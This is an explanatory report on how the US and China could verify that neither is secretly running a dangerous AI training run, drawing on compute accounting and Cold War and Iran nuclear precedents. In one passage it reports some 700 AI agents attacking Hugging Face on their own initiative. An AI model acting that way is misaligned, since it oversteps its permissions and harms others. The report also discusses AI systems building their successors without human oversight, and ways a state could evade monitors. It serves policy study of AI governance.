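# Monitoring Agreements to Confirm That Rival States Are Not Rushing a Dangerous AI Training Run

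## What each side needs to know about the other's training

Under a monitoring agreement on AI training, rival states gather evidence, partly with each other's help, that neither is rushing to build an AI system both consider dangerous. The most important rivals are the United States and China, which have no such agreement as of December 2026. Beijing at first rejected the idea of slowing down, and the two governments have so far agreed only on a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

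Each side wants to know more about the other's training because the technology is developing so quickly. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without necessarily stopping it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes the call to safety measures that keep failing while development outruns government oversight. But a government that slows its own companies has to consider what the other side's companies are doing.

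Each government might well prefer that both hold back rather than both race, but neither wants to hold back alone. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) says this depends on each side having enough confidence that limits bind the other too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Reliable checking can make a deal possible when the two sides could not otherwise reach one.

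Much of the disagreement over whether rough monitoring is good enough is about how much a state would gain from a successful secret run. Suppose a state values that outcome at W, mutual restraint at R, and an open race at O, where W is the largest and O the smallest. If the other side catches the cheating in time, the agreement collapses and both return to the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (W − R) ÷ (W − O). With invented values of 10 for W, 6 for R and 1 for O, that chance is 44 percent. If W is 100, because leaders have come to believe that whoever finishes first wins everything, it is 95 percent. A leader who expects the winner to lose control of the AI would put W below R. Such a leader has no temptation to cheat, and needs only to know that the other side sees things the same way.

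### The run worth catching

A training run is the computation that creates an AI model or improves it. It usually begins with pretraining. The model tries to predict enormous quantities of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to write code and solve science problems at this stage. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do work.

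The three are harder to tell apart in a data center than in theory. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model produces many attempts between updates to its weights. It also puts less load on the connections between chips than pretraining does. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) treats pretraining as the hardest phase to spread over many small sites and the later phases as easier. Inspectors who looked only for pretraining could miss much of the training that makes a new model dangerous.

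Most proposals from 2026 aim mainly to detect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. In June, Scientific American reported Anthropic's view that AI systems may be close to this point, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause. Kaplan argued in December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about whether models will do what people intend. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* puts an "intelligence explosion", the runaway form of this process, first among the things inspectors could help prevent.

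The fear is that a small lead could become a large one before the other side notices, because each generation of models may shorten the work on the next. From the outside, this process would also look different from the single giant run described in earlier proposals. Thousands of copies of a model would write code and run small experiments, which is mostly inference, and one or more larger runs would then build the successor. An assurance that chips are only doing inference is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless the inspecting side also knows which model is running and what work it is doing.

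### Why chips show and purposes do not

Compute, the computing power used for AI, is the part of AI development that another state can most easily see. It is measured in operations for a whole training run or in chips for a facility. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives four reasons for its visibility: frontier training requires it; it takes up physical space, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied; it comes in countable units; and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Rahman adds that a frontier-scale data center draws too much power and covers too much land to be hidden from grid monitoring and satellite imagery.

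Each side also needs to know what the other's chips are being used for. A data center draws power and gives off heat whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is likely to be difficult to distinguish workloads by outward signs such as power consumption when a capable state is trying to deceive.

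The visible hardware does set a limit on how fast a run can go:

length of run = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data. The table applies the formula to totals that Rahman lists. Meta reported the figure for its Llama model, and the research group Epoch AI estimated those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The calculation assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, the field's usual unit of comparison. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and is assumed to achieve 40 percent of that.

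| Training run | Total operations | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 61 days | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 110 days | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 191 days | 19 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days |

The total number of operations in a training run is a less reliable guide to danger than it once was. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than that, including reinforcement learning. In a forum note, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) inferred that unmonitored clusters may soon have enough compute to matter, or may have it already. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest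 models to have used more. Even so, the 2023 threshold would now miss models close to the frontier.

### Watching and judging

In arms control, monitoring means collecting information about what the other side is doing, and verification means judging, from that information and other evidence, whether the other side is keeping the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report on US–Russian nuclear treaties, describes how monitoring leads to verification. Analysts work out from the treaty text what to look for, then assemble data from satellites and inspectors into a picture that is always unclear in places. Political leaders then have to decide whether the findings amount to a violation.

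States monitor each other with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known as national technical means. They do this without the other side's help or permission, whether or not a treaty exists. Inspections, however, happen only by agreement. In the first 11 months of New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty, American teams made 16 inspections in Russia and Russian teams made 17 in the United States.

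National technical means can broadly show a rival's investment in chips and power, but they cannot reliably show what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled cyber operations would give steady access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers. A state that wants this information has to persuade its rival to grant access, or at least to install equipment that reports on what the chips are doing.

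### Six questions

"Neither side is rushing" is too vague to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study by Chinese and Western scholars, discuss how to turn goals of this kind into "concrete, checkable claims". The inspecting side, the state that checks, would need answers to these questions about the inspected side:

1. How many AI chips does it have?
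2. Where are they?
3. What are the declared ones doing?
4. Does it have others that it has not declared?
5. How capable are its newest models?
6. How soon would a violation show?

In a mutual agreement each state asks all six and answers all six.

Open sources already provide a partial count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports Epoch AI's tally of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is much harder. The facilities Epoch has identified house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites and an intelligence service would do better. If the other side consents, the method is fairly simple. The inspected side hands over a list of sites and chips, inspectors count a random sample, and cameras are used to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart consider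 this technically feasible now, but they estimate that chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. The obstacle to inspections is political, because a list of where a country keeps its AI chips is also useful to its enemies. The UN board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it arises with nearly every monitoring tool.

A state working alone learns very little about the third question. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives examples of claims the inspected side could offer to prove: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds tools for this purpose, so it has an interest in the matter, but the examples are useful because they are narrow. In a related approach, the inspected side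 records how its chips' hours were used, the inspecting side checks a sample of the entries, and both sides work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Harack and colleagues expect that monitoring by people, such as inspections and staff interviews, could start comparatively quickly. Devices attached to cables or other equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock.

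Overall, they judge that rules about data-center computations would be unverifiable if states adopted them today, which counts heavily against a quick deal, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that an agreement must cover even secret military and intelligence uses. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Both views can be right. A short deal that exempted military data centers would be far easier to check, but a cheater would know to move its training run there.

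Each side needs to know whether the other has hidden compute, meaning chips it has not reported. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The cooling equipment is usually what reveals a facility. To find smaller sites, a state relies on informants, electricity records and purchase records. If the other state consents to inspections, inspectors can also visit a suspicious building at short notice, and employees who report violations are protected. Even with consent, the inspected state cannot prove that it has no hidden chips.

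A cheater could also split a run among sites too small for anyone to notice. Rahman calculates that 101 sites with 16 advanced chips each, about $91 million of hardware, could match the operations of GPT-4's training over ordinary internet connections. The model would be worse, about as good as one trained in a single data center with 37 percent of those operations. The calculation also allows up to two years for the run. If the run takes that long, finishing it in three months would require at least eight times as many sites, and more in practice, because efficiency drops as sites are added. Dispersal is therefore a much bigger threat to an agreement that lasts years than to one that lasts a few months.

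A state can test the other side's published models, but the unreleased ones matter most here. With the other side's consent, it could receive test results or run its own tests. It would then have to establish that the model being tested is the real one and that the tests bring out what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart regard the science of such evaluations as immature. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, is one candidate for a shared measure. Kaplan considers it a good research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, which is a large omission when the aim is to catch recursive self-improvement.

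### Warning time

The last question is how much warning each side would have of a violation, which determines how useful the other answers are. American officials have called a nuclear treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat, without requiring certainty that they would catch every violation. The equivalent for AI is warning time, the time between detecting a breakout and its success. A breakout means leaving the agreement or secretly breaking it to reach the forbidden capability first.

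If one side starts a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, the run-length formula gives a duration of about 29 days. Inspectors who come once a month may arrive after the run has finished. If a monitoring device raises an alarm on day 3, the other side has 26 days of warning. If its leaders take a week to decide that they believe the alarm, they have 19 days left to act. Doubling the number of chips would cut the run to about two weeks.

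A state can estimate a rival's fastest possible breakout from its own count of the rival's chips, but how early it would detect a breakout depends on what the rival has agreed to: how often inspectors visit, whether devices report continuously, and whether inspectors may question staff. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows with a formal model that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner and the window for a response shrinks. An inspection schedule that gave ample warning in the first month may therefore give too little a year later.

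### What makes an agreement quick

A quick agreement starts within weeks or months of the political decision to have one and lasts months, as an interim deal while the two sides build something better. It relies on declarations, inspectors, interviews, cameras, satellites and perhaps some simple devices on cables and power lines, all of which already exist or need only modest engineering. The UN board likewise expects any scheme to begin with self-reporting and tamper-resistant records, because sophisticated on-chip methods are years off.

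An interim deal can also tolerate some error because it is short. On the assumptions used in the table, a hidden site of 10,000 chips could complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, somewhat more than GPT-4 took and less than half of the estimate for GPT-5. Two governments might accept that, at least if better algorithms have not made a run of that size dangerous in the meantime. In three years, the same site could complete nearly 4 × 10²⁶. A long-term pause regime, a treaty-like system meant to halt or cap AI development for years, cannot overlook such a site. Scher and Thiergart, who have well-resourced state cheaters in mind, want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. An interim deal can settle for much less, provided that it ends or is replaced by something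 stronger before small hidden sites can complete a dangerous amount of computation.

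## The 2026 US–China talks and a joint study by scholars of both countries

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at meetings in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Neither government has announced any outcome of these meetings that would let one side monitor the other's training runs.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments described the outcome of the May talks differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed an agreement to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes both men. A report from Tsinghua CISS, a university research center in Beijing, also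 uses the phrase "intergovernmental dialogue" (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026).

The American written record was thinner. The White House's May 17 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". But according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, only Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly found that, across the summit as a whole, the Americans advertised deals while the Chinese advertised a doctrine. Bessent's aim of keeping AI models from terrorists was also modest, because rivals can share it without seeing inside each other's data centers.

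On September 20 Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how this would work. Five days later the White House published the results of the Washington summit, including a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue would cover "risks and benefits related to SI" and hold its next meeting by November. The two countries would also open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

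The presidents took up AI again in Shenzhen in November, and by early December the two countries still had no monitoring agreement.

### What an incident channel can do

The channel might be used for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that some 700 OpenAI agents attacked on their own initiative in July 2026. If they had attacked a Chinese bank instead, American officials would have needed a quick way to tell Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He added that none of this requires them to trust each other first.

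Under a monitoring agreement, by contrast, information arrives on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the inspecting side has some way to check it. A secret training run that goes to plan causes no incident, so the state behind it has no reason to use the channel. A state can therefore use the channel to answer the six questions in the previous section only if the other side volunteers the answers.

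The proposed channel may not even work well as a hotline. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal also lacks private-sector involvement, a serious gap when companies run the systems most likely to cause an incident. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* offers a fuller design, with industry representatives in its working groups and a joint review after each incident. Such reviews would come a little closer to monitoring, because one government would have to explain what its country's systems had done. The channel could also help under a later monitoring agreement, because an inspecting side that spotted an unexplained building could ask about it before alleging a breach.

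The two governments are discussing inspection-like visits to each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration has been pushing for these visits. The announced AI talks include nothing comparable for data centers.

### The Safe AI Forum study

The most thorough study of such access with Chinese participation came from outside government. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Western and Chinese AI experts together, published the joint study by Shih and colleagues. Its 12 authors include Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong on the Chinese side and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Western side. They draw on past cooperation to examine how far the two countries could go in verifying AI commitments.

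The two countries have little history of cooperation on AI. Their officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gained a way to check the other's word. Older nuclear agreements offer more to draw on, and in *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) applies several lessons from them to AI. He advises working out definitions carefully, assembling technical advisers and starting the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. He also warns against planning for the worst case, which is roughly what Harack and colleagues did when they judged that rules on data-center computations would be unverifiable today.

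The study's central task is to turn a governance goal into claims that an outsider can check. Suppose the goal is that AI systems should not build their successors without human oversight. An inspector cannot measure "oversight", but could check a government's claims that no training run above an agreed size began at a particular site in November, that a named person approved each smaller run, and that the chips listed as serving customers did only that. Even if all three of these illustrative claims were true, a dangerous run could still go ahead somewhere else.

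Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The table shows how each would be used to check the first claim, that no large run began at the site, based on a plain reading of its name.

| Approach | A possible check | An obvious weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors read the site's records and question its engineers | Inspectors may see secrets, and coached staff may mislead them |
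| Proof-based | The operator supplies records that outsiders can test, by mathematics or by re-running samples | The proof does not cover chips missing from the records |
| Infrastructure-based | Devices on cables, power lines or chips report on activity | Both sides have to trust the devices |

The authors describe the approaches as complementary, seemingly because each can make up for weaknesses in another. For example, an inspector can look for chips missing from the records, and a good proof reduces how much the inspector needs to read. The previous section suggests the approaches would also become available at different times, with those that rely on people first and those that need new chip mechanisms last.

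Chinese interest in proof goes beyond this study. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by the same Tsinghua center, Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That would address both sides' fear of espionage. But such a proof covers only what the records contain, so it cannot rule out a forbidden run elsewhere.

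The study also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Each country's engineers would look for back doors in monitoring devices built by the other. Joint development reduces that suspicion but exposes know-how. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined the risk that working with a rival would advance harmful capabilities or leak sensitive information, and found verification research to be one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both that paper and the 2026 study.

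Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI systems. It provides a shared vocabulary and a research agenda, and it commits neither government to anything. Its main value for a quick deal may be that negotiators would not have to start by arguing over what "verification" means.

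### Preparing for limits, or just talking

Supporters of the official dialogue disagree about what it should achieve. Some want the two governments to prepare for verified limits. In a statement of July 28, 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes this statement as its starting point.

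The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the statement's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. IFP considers the first claim the best supported, though uncertain. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. The other two claims rest more on qualitative argument, but IFP judges the possible harm serious enough to justify preparing now. It recommends that the United States use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. At home, it wants the government and industry to build prototypes, including one fully verifiable data center.

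IFP also defines "pacing" more precisely. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would steer its chips and staff toward serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. This version is easier to win political support for than a halt, but harder to monitor. An inspector would have to distinguish a model doing forbidden research from the same model answering customers or doing permitted safety research, and all three use the chips mostly for inference.

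The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared two weeks before the Washington summit. It urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns, share research and follow their September dialogue with a joint presidential statement. It argues that developing methods for controlling AI requires time more than chips, energy or money, and that competition leaves very little time. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but the White House announced no agreement on pacing.

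MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution two weeks before the staff statement, want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each side would adopt whatever it found useful, and neither would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. They think the talks should not resemble arms control, and they reject the hope of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks might constrain both countries' AI development. Red lines might follow once the two governments had rebuilt some trust. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also considers an exchange of testing methods one of the most valuable things the talks could produce.

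Chinese suspicion of American motives is a good reason to start this way. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict its open-source models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes that Chinese state media already accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. IFP's own program includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and gain leverage. Chinese officials asked to open their data centers under the same program could reasonably wonder whether the inspections were meant to verify an agreement or to help extend that lead.

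But parallel action only works for precautions that each country would take anyway. Neither needs the other's promise before it stops terrorists from using its models to make a pathogen. Slowing down is different because each side fears doing it alone, and exchanging best practices does not reduce that fear. The Brookings approach also assumes there is time for trust to grow. If the company leaders are right about 2028, waiting for trust before starting on verification could mean starting too late. Engineers can test monitoring equipment while diplomats keep to modest exchanges, so the two camps could agree on the first year of work, but they would disagree once someone proposed using the equipment to enforce a limit.

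### Who would answer the phone

Both approaches need officials who understand frontier models and can make decisions about them. Asia Society argues that neither government has brought this expertise and authority together, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". MacCarthy and Schonander recall that at the Geneva talks, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted toward trade. But Asia Society thinks the American delegation was itself too generalist and drew on offices without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. The talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

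The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the deepest expertise in testing models on the American side. Five leading developers let it evaluate their models, but the arrangements are voluntary and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out a new executive order. That order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before releasing them. The National Security Agency has more power but is an awkward choice for early talks with China, because it is a spy agency. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

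China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, its industry, science and foreign ministries, its security services and its military, among others. CnAISDA, a newer network of technical institutions, adds some expertise. According to Asia Society, none of them clearly has the authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

Monitoring training would demand still more of both governments. Someone would have to order private companies to admit foreign inspectors, decide which rooms the inspectors could enter, and judge whether a strange reading was a violation or a broken sensor. Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least one to two years. The arrangement would begin with cyber and biological misuse and cover recursive self-improvement only in the most optimistic case. A deal within weeks would therefore need a temporary team with direct backing from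 both presidents. Bessent has that backing on the American side, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

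## Two monitoring arrangements set up within months: Kazakhstan 1986 and Iran 2013

Two nuclear monitoring arrangements started within two months of being agreed, much faster than the one to two years Asia Society estimates for a workable US–China arrangement on AI. In 1986 a private American group had a seismic station running near the main Soviet nuclear test site six weeks after it signed an agreement with Soviet scientists. In the winter of 2013–14, Iran and six world powers put a partial freeze of Iran's nuclear program into effect eight weeks after agreeing on it, with daily access for inspectors. Both arrangements started quickly because most of what they needed already existed, but only some of it exists for AI.

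### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear testing in the summer of 1985 and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda and said nobody could verify it. Underground tests were difficult to verify, and the 1963 test ban treaty had left them out after the two sides failed to agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismometers could detect these tests and estimate their size, but the American ones were outside the Soviet Union.

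Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, wanted to put stations around both countries' test sites. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls first drafting identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. The plan failed because a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also ask Reagan to join the moratorium, so Cochran turned to scientists instead. After talks with Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow. Cochran proposed the stations there on May 22, 1986. Six days later, the Americans and Velikhov's staff drafted an agreement in an afternoon, and the NRDC and the Academy signed it that evening.

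The Americans then had about a month to return with equipment. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, says NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export license in just over a week. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography lent most of the instruments. When the team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials refused to let it travel to the test area. They relented after Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum agreeing that the research did not require recording nuclear tests. The first station began work at Karkaralinsk on July 9. By the end of August there were three stations, all within about 200 kilometers of the test site.

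Cochran now says that Velikhov invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed, and that he never got them. But the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee did endorse the project in a resolution, *On building seismic stations* (1986), on July 9, the day the first station opened. The private agreement moved quickly because Velikhov, who was well connected, took a political risk and his superiors backed him.

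### What the stations could detect

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the team first used standard portable instruments to choose quiet sites while it waited for better ones. Scripps ordered more than $600,000 of new equipment, including sensors for boreholes up to 100 meters deep, where there is less noise from the surface. The Soviet side finished the buildings by November, and the two teams were installing the new equipment in early 1987. Governments that need to monitor AI training soon could also start with crude equipment and replace it during the agreement.

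A nuclear test is hardest to detect inside a large cavern, which muffles the shock waves. In September 1987 the Soviet side set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons near the test site, designed to resemble a muffled nuclear test of one kiloton. The treaty limit at the time was 150 kilotons. All three stations picked up strong signals, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). Waves from an earthquake near New Zealand happened to arrive about a minute before those of one explosion, and the seismologists could easily tell the two apart. Charles Archambeau, who oversaw the project's seismic research, concluded that instruments well over 1,000 kilometers away could detect a muffled one-kiloton test. He was extrapolating and had a stake in the result, but he based his conclusion on measurements that nobody outside the Soviet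 Union had been able to make before.

The three stations were only a demonstration. A 1986 study that Archambeau coauthored estimated that verifying a one-kiloton limit would take 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union.

The Soviet hosts could also shut the stations down. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every test to seal the instruments. Because of delays in restarting them, the stations were down about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the aim was to show that seismometers could detect secret tests, and each shutdown gave the Americans advance notice of a test that Moscow would not previously have announced. Under an actual ban, both sides would have to treat an unexplained shutdown as a warning sign, as would the parties to an AI agreement if a monitor stopped reporting.

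The American government was less accommodating than the Soviet one. Reagan's officials had complained that nobody could verify a test ban, but they refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada unless the seismologists first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. This was an American method of measuring a test's size with a cable in a nearby hole. Moscow would not agree, so the Soviet scientists had to choose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps in a California office.

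### What the project led to

The stations helped settle an old accusation by American officials that Moscow was breaking the 150-kiloton limit. Shock waves weaken less in the rock beneath the Kazakh site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test looked bigger from far away than an American test of the same size. The officials had not corrected for this properly. Early data from the Kazakh stations were consistent with Soviet compliance, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion from broader evidence.

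The project had a limited political effect. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with influencing key moderates, although Congress dropped the measure that fall. A second agreement, in June 1987, provided for five stations that could record Soviet tests, each more than 1,000 kilometers from the test site. The US government took over the funding in 1988. Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that two of the relocated stations later became official monitoring points under the protocol to the 150-kiloton treaty.

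The comprehensive ban that Cochran wanted did not follow. In his testimony, he quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defense official, who wrote in 1988 that time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques would make it easier to stave off demands for such a ban. A government that does not want limits on AI could use the same tactic by repeatedly asking for better monitoring tools.

### How far AI could copy the seismic stations

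Dong cites Cold War seismic monitoring as evidence that states can begin verification before they trust each other. The Kazakhstan project supports this, although it depended on trust between a few scientists.

The project's technical advantages are harder to reproduce. The seismologists had a mature science and ready-made instruments, and everyone knew where the test site was. The locations of many of the largest AI data centers are also public, but the nearest thing to a ready-made instrument is the network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes network taps in its design. A tap has to sit on a cable inside the data center, whereas a seismometer could work from 100 kilometers away. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room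 as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

The timing also helped, because the Soviet Union was not testing in July 1986 and the stations had few secrets to record. AI companies, by contrast, would keep training and serving models throughout an agreement, so monitors would be near sensitive data from the first day. A private group could perhaps still arrange a demonstration at one willing data center in each country, though this would fall about as far short of a working monitoring system as three stations did of 40.

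### A six-month freeze in Iran

Governments ran the Iranian arrangement from the start. On November 24, 2013, Iran and the E3+3 (France, Germany, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and the United States) completed the *Joint Plan of Action* in Geneva. The six governments wanted to negotiate a lasting settlement without Iran's nuclear program advancing in the meantime.

The main concern was enriched uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, and weapons use about 90 percent. Iran had been enriching some of its uranium to nearly 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The table shows what the negotiators agreed on for the first six months and what they left for later.

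| Subject | First six months | Left for the final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Nothing above 5 percent; dilution of half the 20 percent stock and conversion of the rest to oxide | Permitted levels, locations and stocks |
| Centrifuges | No additional machines; production only to replace damaged ones | Total enrichment capacity |
| Arak reactor, a possible source of plutonium | No fuel and no new components | A full resolution of concerns about the reactor |
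| Inspection | Daily access at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants; controlled visits to centrifuge workshops and uranium mines | Ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access |
| Sanctions | Limited, reversible relief | An end to all nuclear-related sanctions |
| Duration | Six months, renewable by mutual consent | The length of the long-term limits |

The plan also assigned a joint commission to help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, resolve its concerns about Iran's past and present nuclear work. Settling all of this first would have delayed the freeze until the talks ended.

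Daily access gave the other side more warning time. The surveillance records at Natanz and Fordow were offline, so inspectors had to visit the plants to review them. They had previously had access every few weeks, but daily visits let them find a suspicious recording within about a day, without new technology for sending the footage abroad. The White House said the daily reviews were meant to shorten detection time, in a summary published by The Iran Primer (*White House*, 2014). Under an AI agreement, inspectors could likewise collect logs in person every day until both sides accept a secure connection.

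The visits to centrifuge workshops addressed the risk of a secret plant elsewhere. Inspectors at Natanz could not see such a plant, but it would need centrifuges, so Iran had to supply figures showing that new machines only replaced damaged ones. The AI equivalent would be tracking new chips from the factory or the border to the data center.

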